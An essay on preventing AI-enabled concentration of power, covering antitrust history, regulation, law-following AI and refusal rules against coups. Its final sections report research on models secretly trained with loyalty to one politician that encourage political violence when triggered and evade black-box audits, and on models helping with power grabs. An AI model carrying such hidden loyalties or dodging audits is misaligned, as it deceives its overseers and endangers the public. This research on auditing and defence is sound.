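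These are mostly conduct rules, which tell companies what they must or must not do with their systems. Experts advising California's governor have proposed a state power to shut down dangerous models, which would also limit capacity. None of these rules depends on a developer's opinions. But oversight would become a belief rule if inspectors began to judge a model's political outlook as well as its ability to make weapons.

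A regulator that controls companies may answer to the president. Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court has allowed presidents to dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. If heads of government pose most of the risk, an agency with power over every frontier model could be especially useful to a would-be autocrat. Several designs she describes would reduce this danger. Congress could give the agency its own source of funding and write its duties and deadlines into law, with default rules that take effect if it misses a deadline. Citizens and state attorneys general could sue to enforce the rules, so a president who controlled the agency could not protect a friendly company just by telling the agency not to enforce them.

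Regulators and auditors can't investigate problems they haven't heard about, so it matters that employees can report them. Months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI staff warned managers that the company was not adequately monitoring new models during tests, but the managers told them that testing had to keep to the release schedule. A whistleblower law could let such employees go to a regulator or a legislative committee without losing their jobs. It would be a conduct rule, because it forbids employers to retaliate, and it could also protect officials who expose government abuses.

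Whistleblower protection also works better when a company's employees hold different political and moral views. A pacifist might object to a weapons contract that a colleague thinks harmless, while a libertarian might be the first to worry about a surveillance tool. A company that hired only people who shared its founders' views would lose some of these warnings. It would lose many more if it replaced its staff with obedient AI, because whistleblower laws would then have no employees to protect.

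Public ownership is a more drastic option. It would stop any private owner, whatever their beliefs, from controlling the most powerful models. It could prevent a company from capturing the state, and it would give the public the profits if AI replaced much of human labour. But full nationalisation would put the army and the most capable AI under the same government. Although lawful, this would have the same effect as a forced seizure, and the head of government would no longer need a company's cooperation.

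The danger depends on how much the state owns and who controls its share. A government that owned one developer out of five would have its own experts and models for examining the other four, and people outside the government would still have models for examining the government. If it owned all five, there might be nobody else in the country who could tell what its AI was doing. Congress could give the government's shares to trustees whom the president can't dismiss. The state could also own non-voting shares that pay dividends, which would spread the wealth without giving officials control of the models.

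US courts have reversed a government seizure of private industry before. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The steel companies sued, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it, and he gave the mills back. Truman still needed steelworkers to run the mills, and he was willing to obey the court. A president who had seized AI systems that could do their own research and defend their own data centres would need less cooperation from other people, and a court might find it much harder to force the systems' return.

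Nationalisation could also narrow the range of opinion, even without any rule about what people may believe. If a government owned every capable model, churches, newspapers and opposition parties would all have to use AI that officials had trained. Each new government could retrain it to suit its own outlook. A law that let private groups keep training their own models, or use foreign ones, would give them some protection if those models were good enough to be useful.

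## What anti-monopoly law did to private power and to the range of opinion

A government can also limit a company's power without owning the company. Anti-monopoly law, which Americans call antitrust, has allowed this for more than a century, in principle without regard to what a company's owners believe. The media industry offers the best evidence on how such limits affect the range of opinion, because governments have both restricted who owns the outlets and regulated what they broadcast.

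### Five tools

Suppose a railway company owns the only line to a coalfield and one of the mines there. It charges the other mines so much for transport that they are going out of business.

If a railway company owned a coal mine and favoured it over competing mines, a court could break the company up so that the railway no longer gained by favouring that mine. Legislators could instead ban all railways from mining, which would prevent the same problem in other coalfields. A duty to serve all comers would leave the company whole but require it to carry every mine's coal on the same terms. If the company's advantage came from a patented brake, compulsory licensing would require it to let competitors use the patent, free or for a set fee. If someone built a second line to the coalfield, regulators could use merger control to stop the first railway from buying it.

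All of these tools apply regardless of anyone's opinions. A duty to serve everyone even protects unpopular opinions, because a telephone company that must connect every caller can't cut off a political party or religious sect that its directors dislike.

American antitrust law restricts conduct more than size. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade and the use of unfair means to monopolise a market, but a company that wins a monopoly with a better product has not broken it. Some reformers wanted to limit size itself. *Antitrust and Democracy* (Crane, 2018) describes a report that President Johnson secretly commissioned in 1967. The report proposed that the attorney general seek out industries dominated by a few companies and split them until no company had more than 12% of its market, which would have required at least nine companies in each industry. Congress never adopted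 the idea.

### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded Standard Oil in 1870, and within about a decade it controlled around 90% of American oil refining. It bought up competitors and obtained secret discounts from railways. The federal government sued in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to dissolve the group. The parent company had to hand its shares in 33 subsidiaries to its own shareholders, which left 34 separate companies.

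The breakup of Standard Oil reduced Rockefeller's power less than one might expect from the number of new companies. He and the other shareholders owned the same proportion of each company as they had of the group. Many of the companies also sold oil in different regions, so at first they had little reason to compete. Their share prices rose, and Rockefeller became even richer. The companies became more independent of one another over the following decades, though two of the largest merged in 1999 to form ExxonMobil.

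If a court split an AI developer in the same way, a founder with most of the votes would still control all the resulting companies. To disperse power, the court would also have to make the largest shareholders sell some of their holdings.

### AT&T in 1956 and 1984

AT&T's Bell System ran most of the American telephone network, and its subsidiary Western Electric made the equipment. The Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate the two companies, because Bell bought from its own subsidiary and so shut out other manufacturers. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell for military work, opposed a break-up. Under a 1956 settlement, Bell stayed intact but had to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of most other businesses, including selling computers.

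The free licences let economists measure how much a monopolist's patents had been holding back invention. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared how much later invention built on Bell's patents and on closely matched patents from other companies, before and after the settlement. The settlement led to about 17% more inventions that built on Bell's patents than there would otherwise have been, mostly because of young and small companies.

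The published version of the study, by Watzinger and colleagues (2020), found that the increase lasted but occurred only outside telecommunications. A likely reason is that Bell still bought its equipment from Western Electric. Someone who invented a better telephone switch could use Bell's patents for free but had almost no one to sell it to. The 17% estimate depends on the matched patents closely reflecting what would have happened without the settlement. It also comes from a single company, whose exceptional laboratory had invented the transistor.

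The Justice Department sued again in 1974, and this time AT&T agreed to a break-up, which took effect in 1984. AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and most of its laboratories. Its local telephone companies became seven regional ones, which could not make equipment themselves and had to connect every long-distance company, including rivals such as MCI, on the same terms as AT&T. In return, AT&T was free to sell computers. This break-up was also partly reversed when one of the regional companies bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name.

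### The political case against monopoly

Anti-monopoly law has always had aims beyond lower prices and new inventions. Louis Brandeis, who joined the Supreme Court in 1916, thought very large companies threatened democracy and called this the "curse of bigness". ProMarket describes how the law professor Tim Wu has revived the phrase to warn that economic concentration is again helping authoritarian politicians.

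Robert Pitofsky, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, made the political case for antitrust in 1979. He argued that concentrated wealth creates antidemocratic pressure and leaves the welfare of many people to the discretion of a few. He also expected the state to take more control of an economy dominated by a few very large companies, which gives people who dislike big government a reason to support antitrust.

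In Germany, professors at Freiburg argued for protecting competition on the grounds of freedom. Franz Böhm, Walter Eucken and Hans Grossmann-Doerth wrote a manifesto in 1936, under Nazi rule, and their school became known as ordoliberalism. Ordoliberals blamed the collapse of German democracy partly on a legal system that could not disperse private economic power. They considered people free when no private actor could control them arbitrarily, which is close to Pettit's idea of non-domination. They wanted the state to have a constitutional duty to protect competition, even where a monopoly would be more efficient. Their ideas influenced European competition law for decades.

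The Allies tried to put the political case into practice after the Second World War. At Potsdam in 1945 they agreed to break up Germany's cartels and trusts, and the American military government set up a Decartelization Branch, which had 94 lawyers and investigators at its peak. Its one major success was the breakup of IG Farben, a chemical company that had supplied the German army and run a factory at Auschwitz. By 1952 the Allies had split Farben into Bayer, BASF, Hoechst and six smaller companies.

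The branch had 70 other targets and achieved little against them. According to *De-Nazifying by De-Cartelizing* (Crane, 2023), American generals wanted a strong West Germany as a barrier against the Soviet Union, and businessmen in the occupation government thought break-ups would delay recovery. The British and French gave the programme little help, and few Germans supported it. Crane adds that an army, itself centralised, was unlikely to care much about dispersing power.

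Something similar happened in Japan. The occupation authorities dissolved the holding companies through which a few families controlled the zaibatsu, conglomerates such as Mitsui and Mitsubishi that spanned banking, mining and manufacturing. But as the Cold War began, they dropped most of their plans to break up other large companies. Many former zaibatsu companies later regrouped by buying one another's shares. A government that believes it is in an AI race with a rival state would face the same temptation to leave its strongest companies alone.

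### Whether monopolies helped Hitler

Many of the politicians behind post-war antitrust law believed that monopolies had brought Hitler to power. Emanuel Celler read Congress a report to that effect while sponsoring the Celler-Kefauver Act of 1950, which closed loopholes in American merger law.

Historians mostly reject the claim in this form. *Tim Wu's Bad History* (Stapp 2019) collects their findings. Before 1933 the Nazi Party got most of its money from members' dues and admission fees for its meetings, and most business leaders backed Paul von Hindenburg against Hitler in the 1932 presidential election. Large donations came only after Hitler became chancellor. In February 1933 Hermann Göring invited 27 leading industrialists to a reception and told them that the coming election would be the last for some time. The banker Hjalmar Schacht then asked them for 3 million reichsmarks. The historian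 Thomas Childers describes this more as political extortion than as enthusiastic support.

Crane accepts most of this but argues that concentrated industry made it easier for Hitler to turn his chancellorship into a dictatorship. The Nazis started with only three of eleven cabinet posts, and soldiers did not swear allegiance to Hitler until August 1934. Industry was easier to take over because companies had already organised it into cartels. Germany had about 2,100 cartel agreements by 1930, compared with four in 1865. In July 1933 the government gave itself the power to force companies into cartels, then used them to direct and watch entire industries.

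Monopolies could also bargain with the new government. Hitler could offer Farben lasting profits from rearmament in return for its support. He could not have promised monopoly profits to everyone in an industry with hundreds of competitors, and no small company could have offered him as much support.

Large employers then helped to spread the party's ideology. Farben, which had 120,000 employees and owned several newspapers, dismissed its Jewish managers and lined up its workers to hear Nazi speeches. From August 1933 Krupp, the arms manufacturer, fired any worker who refused to give the Nazi salute. A single decision by Krupp's managers imposed a political test on its whole workforce. Hundreds of small employers would each have had to make that decision, and some might have delayed.

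Crane's narrower claim is plausible but hard to prove. The Nazis themselves caused some of the concentration by creating new cartels and helping Farben take over companies in conquered countries. Many cartels consisted of small and medium-sized companies, so collusion may have mattered more than size. Small businessmen also supported Hitler more than the big industrialists did. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Stapp quotes, asks how much industrial concentration could explain dictatorship in countries such as Russia, China and Cuba. The United States had three industrial companies larger than Farben and relaxed its antitrust laws during both world wars, yet remained a democracy.

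Stapp also warns that antitrust powers can help an authoritarian. The Nazis' 1920 programme called for nationalising trusts and for local governments to take over the large department stores, most of which had Jewish owners. In 2016 Donald Trump promised to block AT&T's purchase of Time Warner, which owned CNN, a news channel he accused of bias. His Justice Department sued the following year and lost. An official who can choose which mergers to oppose can use a capacity rule to punish opinions. Fixed limits that apply to every company make this harder, as do judges who demand evidence.

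Most of the steps that made Farben dominant would break today's antitrust law. It began as two groups of companies that coordinated prices from 1904 and merged into a single company in 1925. In *Fascism and Monopoly*, Crane (2020) therefore doubts that protecting democracy requires much stricter law. This is less reassuring for AI, because a developer that used its own models to build better ones could gain a decisive advantage without buying rivals or colluding with them.

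### More newspapers, more opinions

The Associated Press, a news agency owned by its member newspapers, used to let members obstruct applications from their local competitors, which could make it hard for a new paper to get national and foreign news. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled that this broke antitrust law, citing the public's need for information from "diverse and antagonistic sources". The Court stopped established papers from combining to keep others out, without dictating what any paper printed.

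Limits on media ownership follow the same approach. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, has restricted how many stations one company may own in a local market. France has barred newspaper purchases that would give the buyer more than 30% of circulation.

These rules rest on the assumption that separate owners will publish different opinions. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2014) tested this in *Competition and Ideological Diversity*, using American daily newspapers from 1924, when most papers had past or present ties to the Republicans or the Democrats. Of the 1,910 towns and cities in their sample, 338 had more than one daily. In 54% of those 338, readers could choose between a Republican paper and a Democratic one.

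Readers preferred papers that shared their politics, so the first paper in a town usually sided with the local majority. The second paper had a reason to differ, because two papers with the same politics would compete for the same readers and advertisers. Among towns with similar voters, a new paper was 28 percentage points less likely to be Republican if the existing paper was Republican than if it was Democratic.

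Gentzkow and colleagues then built a model of these choices and used it to simulate different conditions.

| Simulated condition | Towns with papers from both parties | Households that read both |
|---|---|---|
| Normal competition | 143 | 2.9% |
| Papers ignore their competitors' politics | 68 | 1.4% |
| One owner for all papers in a town | 62 | 1.1% |
| Papers agree on subscription prices | 157 | 2.1% |
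| Papers agree on advertising prices | 225 | 5.2% |
| Government pays the most beneficial subsidy | 704 | 13.3% |

Competition roughly doubled the number of towns with papers from both parties. Giving each town's papers a single owner more than halved that number, mainly because the owner opened fewer papers. This is good evidence for ownership limits, which can increase disagreement without officials judging what papers print.

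More competition did not always help, though. When papers agreed on advertising prices, they earned more from each reader, so more papers could survive. Since 1933, American law has allowed a similar arrangement in which papers share business operations but keep separate newsrooms. A subsidy for every copy sold, whatever the paper's politics, did far more than any of the competition policies.

The simulations cover towns of 3,000 to 100,000 people before television and include only two kinds of opinion, so a socialist paper could not add to the diversity they measure. Few households read papers from both sides, even when they had the choice. Gentzkow and colleagues had found earlier that partisan papers did not change the parties' average vote share. A second paper could still matter, for instance by reporting a scandal that the first ignored.

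### The Fairness Doctrine and talk radio

The FCC also regulated content through the Fairness Doctrine, which from 1949 required broadcasters to cover controversial public issues and air contrasting views on them. The reasoning was that the airwaves had room for only a few stations, so each should serve people who could not have their own. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning for broadcasters in 1969, but in 1974 it struck down a Florida law that gave politicians a right to reply in newspapers.

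The fairness doctrine applied to left-wing and right-wing stations alike, so it wasn't quite a belief rule. But it made officials decide which issues were controversial and whether a station had treated them fairly. It may also have discouraged debate. A station that broadcast an attack on a planned dam might owe the dam's supporters free airtime, and could avoid this by playing music instead. The FCC investigated whether the doctrine had this "chilling" effect, and abolished the doctrine in 1987.

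If the Fairness Doctrine had discouraged debate, stations should have broadcast more of it after the doctrine ended. Hazlett and Sosa (1997), in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, tested this with data on AM and FM radio programming. They found that informational programming increased sharply after the rules ended, which suggests that the doctrine had reduced the discussion it was supposed to encourage.

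Other changes may explain part of the increase. Music listeners were moving from AM to FM, which sounds better, so AM stations needed something else to broadcast. Satellites had also made it cheap to send one talk show to hundreds of stations. More talk programming also doesn't mean that the speakers disagreed with one another.

Critics reply that most of them agreed. *The Structural Imbalance of Political Talk Radio* (Halpin, Heidbreder and colleagues, 2007) examined 257 news and talk stations owned by the five largest commercial radio companies. According to The Washington Times (2007), it found that 91% of the stations' weekday political talk was conservative and 9% was liberal. These figures leave out public radio, television and the internet, so they don't measure everything Americans heard. But people who got their politics mainly from commercial talk radio would rarely have heard the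 liberal side.

The end of the Fairness Doctrine may not have caused this imbalance. In 1996 Congress abolished the national limit on how many radio stations a company could own, and the largest companies bought hundreds more. Halpin and colleagues want stricter ownership limits as well as public-interest requirements. Ownership limits would help if these purchases caused the imbalance, but if most talk-radio listeners simply wanted conservative hosts, more owners might have broadcast the same shows.

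The evidence therefore favours limiting ownership over regulating content, though the case is stronger for newspapers than for radio. Even with many owners, outlets whose opinions attract few customers may need other support, such as a subsidy that doesn't depend on their views.

### Where the tools could reach AI

The AI industry has four main layers: chips, cloud computing, models and the applications that people build on them. The five tools fit some layers better than others.

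| Tool | Where it could apply | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Break-up | Companies that own both data centres and a frontier developer | Slow, and the parts may keep the same owners |
| Ban on other lines of business | Cloud companies that train frontier models | Could leave fewer frontier developers |
| Duty to serve all comers | Chips, cloud computing and access to models | Suppliers must be able to refuse dangerous uses |
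| Compulsory licensing | Chip designs and software, and perhaps models | Could spread dangerous capabilities |
| Merger control | All four layers | Does not restrain a company that grows by itself |

Chips and cloud computing most resemble railways and telephone networks, because every developer depends on a few suppliers. SpaceX competes with Anthropic through SpaceXAI but also rents computing power to it, so it could weaken Anthropic by raising the price or ending the contract. A duty to serve all developers on equal terms would prevent this without breaking up any company. That duty would be harder to impose on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which American courts can't easily regulate.

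A ban on cloud companies training frontier models would go further, but it could backfire. Of the five leading developers, it would affect Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, and probably Meta's AI lab, whose parent owns huge data centres. If all three stopped training models and nobody replaced them, OpenAI's share of the computing power used by the leading developers would rise from 28% to about 60%, because only Anthropic would remain alongside it. It would be better to spin off the three as independent companies, as the 1984 settlement did with AT&T's local telephone companies.

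Splitting an AI developer differs from splitting an oil company because both halves can keep a full copy of the same model. They would have to divide the chips and staff, but neither would lose its existing capability. Both models would start with the same training and political outlook, so having a second owner would not immediately widen the range of opinion.

The 12% limit from the 1960s would be much harsher. If regulators had defined the market as the computing power that the five leading developers used in December 2025, all but SpaceXAI would have exceeded the limit.

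For applications, a duty to serve would protect pluralism directly. A developer could not refuse to serve a religious school because of its teachings, but it would still need to be able to refuse anyone who wanted help making a biological weapon. Exceptions to the duty would have to specify forbidden conduct, because a vague exception for "harmful" customers would let the developer exclude unpopular ones. Some cases would remain difficult, such as OpenAI's decision to cut off Victor Miller's chatbot candidate for mayor.

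A government could also regulate the largest developers as public utilities, like electricity companies. A regulator would approve their prices and terms of service and might stop them from entering other businesses. This approach resembles the 1956 settlement with AT&T, which accepted a monopoly and tried to control it. The regulator would gain detailed control over everyone's supply of AI, and a president who could dismiss the regulator would have that control too.

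Antitrust lawsuits may be too slow for AI. The Standard Oil case took about five years and the second AT&T case took ten. If the recent pace continued, the length of the cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete would double more than ten times during a five-year case. Rules that apply in advance, such as merger control and duties to serve, are therefore more likely to work than a break-up that begins after one company has pulled ahead.

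It is also unclear whether having more AI companies would lead to more varied opinions. A newspaper in 1924 could make money by pleasing half a town, but an AI developer usually sells the same model to customers of every party and may prefer to offend nobody. Some developers try to stand out politically, though. Elon Musk, for example, has promoted SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok as an alternative to models he considers "woke". The newspaper evidence suggests that political differences between models are more likely if customers want them and the companies have separate owners.

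However, more competitors could make AI less safe. A company that stops to investigate a dangerous result may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the pressure to keep going grows if several rivals are close behind. Compulsory licensing of models could also give more people access to dangerous abilities.

### Agreeing to slow down

Antitrust law could also stop AI companies from jointly slowing AI development. On 12 September 2026, Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI progress and improving safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four chatbot subscribers sued all four companies six days later and hope to represent subscribers across the country.

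The subscribers argue that rivals who agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition give customers less for their money. They believe the coordination began earlier, and point to a July statement in which senior employees of several developers called for government support for a global effort to slow automated AI development.

The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But the July statement described intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The freedom to slow down alone is of little use to a company if doing so would only hand the lead to its rivals.

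The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, since executives can support the same idea in public without one. If they do, safety concerns may not be a good defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society said that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the Court held that competitors can't justify such a restriction by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Competitors who want an exception would have to ask Congress for it.

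Amodei had anticipated the problem. He suggested that the government mediate the companies' discussions "or at least enable" them, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. Regulators could instead publish guidance on what they were likely to accept, which officials could easily change if companies abused it. But guidance would not stop private lawsuits like this one, whereas a waiver passed by Congress could.

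The United States has exempted companies from antitrust law before. During the Second World War, the Roosevelt administration gave companies immunity for work that supported the war effort, and it let the secretaries of war and the navy veto antitrust prosecutions. In 1970 Congress exempted newspapers that share their business operations but keep separate newsrooms. An AI waiver could similarly let developers share the results of dangerous-capability tests and agree on when to pause training, while they continue to set their own prices and build their own models. Congress could also give the waiver an expiry date and require the companies to publish records of their meetings.

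A slowdown could make a decisive advantage less likely, because a lead of a few months matters less when capability doubles more slowly. But companies that meet regularly to agree on their pace may find it easier to act together in other ways, like Simpson's three masters.

The effect on pluralism would depend on what the companies agreed about. If they agreed only on when to pause training, each could still build models with a different outlook. If they also agreed on how their models should answer political or religious questions, people who disliked the answers would have no leading competitor to turn to. A waiver should therefore list the technical subjects that companies may discuss and exclude how their models answer questions of opinion.

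## AI systems that refuse to help seize power

Breaking up an AI company changes who controls its systems, but the new owners can still order them to do anything. A further safeguard is to train the systems to refuse certain orders, as soldiers and officials sometimes do. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some commanders refused orders, which probably prevented a greater catastrophe, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. Legislators managed to meet and voted within hours to end martial law. If obedient AI had run those army units, the president could have carried out his orders without the commanders' cooperation.

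### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in government should be loyal to whoever directs them, but only within the law. For example, an agent at the tax office would let the minister decide which kinds of return to check first, but would refuse to search an opponent's returns without legal grounds. The paper calls an agent without this limit an "AI henchman".

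The idea comes from the law of agency, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains, such people must still obey the law. Otherwise employers could profit from crimes by telling their staff to commit them.

Human officials also have personal reasons to obey the law, since they can go to prison or be sued. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops his medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner could sue the warden. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue, because the system is not a person under the relevant law, the state may be immune, and the medical staff didn't know the note was false. This makes it more important to stop an AI official from breaking the law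 in the first place.

O'Keefe and colleagues would bar AI agents from sensitive government work unless someone has demonstrated that the agents reliably follow the law. Keeping AI out of government altogether would be simpler, but they doubt that this is wise in general, because the public would lose the benefits, rival states might use it anyway, and officials may need AI to supervise other AI.

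### Which law, and who interprets it

It is much more important for an AI agent to obey the constitution and the law against murder than the law against jaywalking. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, point out that strictly obeying every law could be harmful. People often object to perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and legislators may never have meant some rules to apply so strictly.

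Existing law may also permit too much. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions that are harmless when people do them become harmful when AI does them at much greater speed and scale. Amodei made a similar point about surveillance in his dispute with the Department of War. Many laws also depend on a person's intent, which is hard to establish for an AI system.

When the law is unclear, an AI agent that relied on its own reading might reach a conclusion no court would accept, and then act on it. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule. Its prediction would have to leave out illegitimate ways of winning, such as bribing the judge, hiding evidence or getting a presidential pardon.

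But many rules that bind a president will probably never come before a court. The US president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the whole executive branch. If AI agents had to accept these, a president could make them treat an order as lawful by declaring it lawful. Giving judges the final word is also risky, because a single judge's ruling might change the behaviour of every law-following system in the country. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

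### When the law is unjust

A would-be ruler may be able to change the law before breaking it. In March 1933, after the police had arrested many Communist deputies, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. AI officials trained to follow whatever law was in force would have carried out the cabinet's laws. They might have refused if they had considered the vote invalid, but then they would have been judging the government's legitimacy.

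Laws can also be unjust without a change of regime. The US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required officials to help return people who had escaped from slavery. Many Northerners defied it, but an AI marshal that followed the law would have helped the slaveholders.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that in a republic, the law is a more legitimate source of values than any other single source, and certainly more legitimate than the opinions of an AI company's staff. They don't claim that obeying the law is enough, and they accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. A ban on illegal acts doesn't by itself require an AI system to carry out every legal order, so developers could add further grounds for refusal. But each addition gives developers more say over what a government can do.

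### Narrower rules

Some proposals ask AI systems to make fewer legal judgements. Forethought suggests that, at a minimum, government AI should not help anyone undermine the constitutional order, though it admits this is hard to assess. It also suggests physical limits, such as weapons that do not work in certain places (near parliament, for example), which do not require the AI to judge whether an order is constitutional.

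Cotra is more concerned about the company that makes the AI. She writes that if the police and the army depended on a model loyal to its developer's chief executive, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the whole government. She proposes that models obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training a model to do otherwise. Her proposal leaves open who interprets the law.

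### One emergency decree under three rules

Suppose hackers delete part of the voter register four days before an election that the president is likely to lose. The constitution allows her to take "necessary measures" in an emergency. She postpones the election for six months and orders the army to keep legislators out of their chamber, which she says is unsafe. Her lawyers consider this legal, while most legislators call it a coup. The constitutional court needs a week to decide. AI systems control the army's vehicles and drones, and how they respond to her order depends on the wording of their rule against helping anyone seize power.

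**"Refuse any order that a court would probably find illegal."** Suppose the systems estimate a 45% chance that the court would overturn the order to close the chamber. Since this is below 50%, they obey, and the legislators are locked out for at least a week. With a 20% threshold they would have refused, so whoever chose the threshold decided the outcome. The president could also have lowered the estimate by appointing sympathetic judges.

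Under the rule **"Refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately,"** the systems have to decide whether the decree is legitimate, which is what the country disagrees about. A developer who trained them mostly on examples of governments that collapsed in a crisis might get systems that obey, while one who used examples of presidents who abused emergencies might get systems that refuse. Both developers could be sincere, but one of them would have settled a national dispute without being elected. If the systems also judged the same decree differently depending on the president's party, the rule would work as a belief rule.

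Under the rule "Never use force to stop a legislature, court or electoral authority from meeting, whoever gives the order," the AI systems refuse to close the chamber but still deliver supplies and help repair the voter register. They take no position on whether the election should go ahead, and the legislators can meet to vote on the decree. The president's supporters and opponents can both check in advance what the rule forbids. However, the rule doesn't address the postponed election, and it would also protect legislators who were meeting to cancel the election themselves. People would have to deal with those cases.

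This last rule restricts pluralism the least. A seminary and an atheist society could use AI tutors that taught opposite things about God, while neither tutor would help close a parliament by force. Giving models broad values would require developers to settle many more disputes like the one about God. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that legal limits would let developers and users give AI agents more varied values, because the limits would solve most of the problems that developers now try to solve with values.

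AI systems that share a rule are still more likely to make the same mistakes. If 45% of 1,000 human officers thought the president's order was illegal, hundreds of them might refuse it, whereas a thousand copies of one model would probably all obey or all refuse. Having several models from developers with different views is therefore more useful when a rule requires a lot of judgement than when it forbids a clearly described act.

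### Whether current models refuse

Current chatbots often help people who want to take power from others. *PowerBench* tested 24 models, half American and half Chinese, on 576 requests in English. In some requests, the user wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone. In others, the user wanted to make someone else lose power, and in the rest, the user wanted to take another party's power for themselves. None of the requests specified a method, so the models could not refuse on the grounds that the method was illegal.

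On average, the models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power, 14.5% of requests to make someone lose it and 23.6% of requests to take it. They refused more often when more people stood to lose power, rejecting 13.8% of requests to take it from an individual and 41.3% of requests to take it from a whole society. They still gave at least some help with more than half of the requests to take power from a whole society. Average refusal rates on power-related requests ranged from 1% to 35% across individual models.

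A higher refusal rate isn't always better. An employee who wants to replace her boss is trying to take power, but helping her is usually fine. The wider test also included fictional settings. The rates therefore measure how cautious the models are about power, not how often they would join a coup.

The models' odds of refusing to help with a power grab were also 16% lower when the United States was the target than when the user was American. Both American and Chinese models showed this bias. It did not appear in a comparison set of requests that models tend to refuse for reasons unrelated to power. The bias was small in absolute terms, but it could still matter if billions of requests passed through the same few models. When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusing to help with a power grab roughly doubled, which would be useful if one compromised system tried to recruit others.

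The test has several weaknesses. Each request was a single message, so the test doesn't show what happens if a user argues back or splits a plan into harmless-looking steps. The models answered with their reasoning turned off. A single AI judge graded all the answers, though it agreed with the majority of human graders on 88% of a sample of 60. The test also covered only advice, whereas a coup would need AI agents to act.

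The requests in Andrew Hall's Dictatorship Eval are more explicit. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) adapts 96 of them, twelve in each of eight categories that include military coups, election manipulation and the suppression of opponents. The study also examines whether models refuse requests for ordinary political criticism. This matters because a model that refused both to plan a coup and to criticise the government would help whoever was already in power.

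### Secret loyalties and audits

A refusal rule offers little protection if someone can secretly train the model to make an exception. A model with a secret loyalty could refuse to help every plotter except one, and it would pass any test that did not involve that person.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small open-weight models to favour one politician. When a user already held extreme views that would benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, for example through political violence. They did this in about 70% of the test conversations designed to trigger it, but in no more than 1% of those about a different politician. Otherwise the models behaved normally.

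Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty by talking to the models. Unless they used the politician's name, all five of their standard techniques failed every time, even when they used what they knew about the trigger. With the name, the most successful technique worked in five of 30 attempts on one model, so an auditor who guessed the right name might notice something. But when the training data also included a lot of ordinary conversation, no technique worked more than once in 30 attempts.

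An automated auditing agent did not solve the problem. Even when it knew both the name and the trigger, it elicited loyal-looking behaviour from the smallest model in 40% of audits and from the untrained version of the same model in 70%, so an auditor relying on this test could have flagged the wrong model.

Inspecting the training data worked better. A separate AI model read samples of the data and picked out suspicious conversations even when they were rare, although it made more mistakes the rarer they were. Lamerton and Roger also describe a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, in which some teams trained models with hidden objectives and other teams tried to discover those objectives. Asking the models about their objectives never worked under realistic conditions, but tools that examined the models' internal workings could reveal them.

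How hard it is to audit a model for hidden behaviour also depends on how the model was trained. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalties to particular countries. Models that learned the behaviour from documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations. Further training to avoid detection made models even harder to audit.

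These experiments don't show how well audits would work on a frontier model. A more capable model might hide a loyalty better. But a loyalty broad enough to help run a coup would have to affect behaviour in many more situations, which could make it easier to find.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports a less hidden case that has already occurred, in which a deployed frontier model systematically looked up one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Customers and journalists can put pressure on a company over a loyalty like this only if someone has found it.

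### What independent verification would need

Auditors who can only chat with a finished model are likely to miss a narrow loyalty, so they would need access to its training data and internal workings. They would have to check almost all of the data. If one training example in 10,000 were suspicious, a random sample of 100 would have about a 1% chance of including a suspicious one. AI systems can do this checking, which involves too much text for people to read.

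Auditors could also list the likely beneficiaries of a secret loyalty and test for loyalty to each by name. Few people are in a position to use a secretly loyal army, so the list should probably include the developer's chief executive, senior researchers and largest shareholders, as well as the head of state. It would never be complete, since a foreign spy might have inserted the loyalty.

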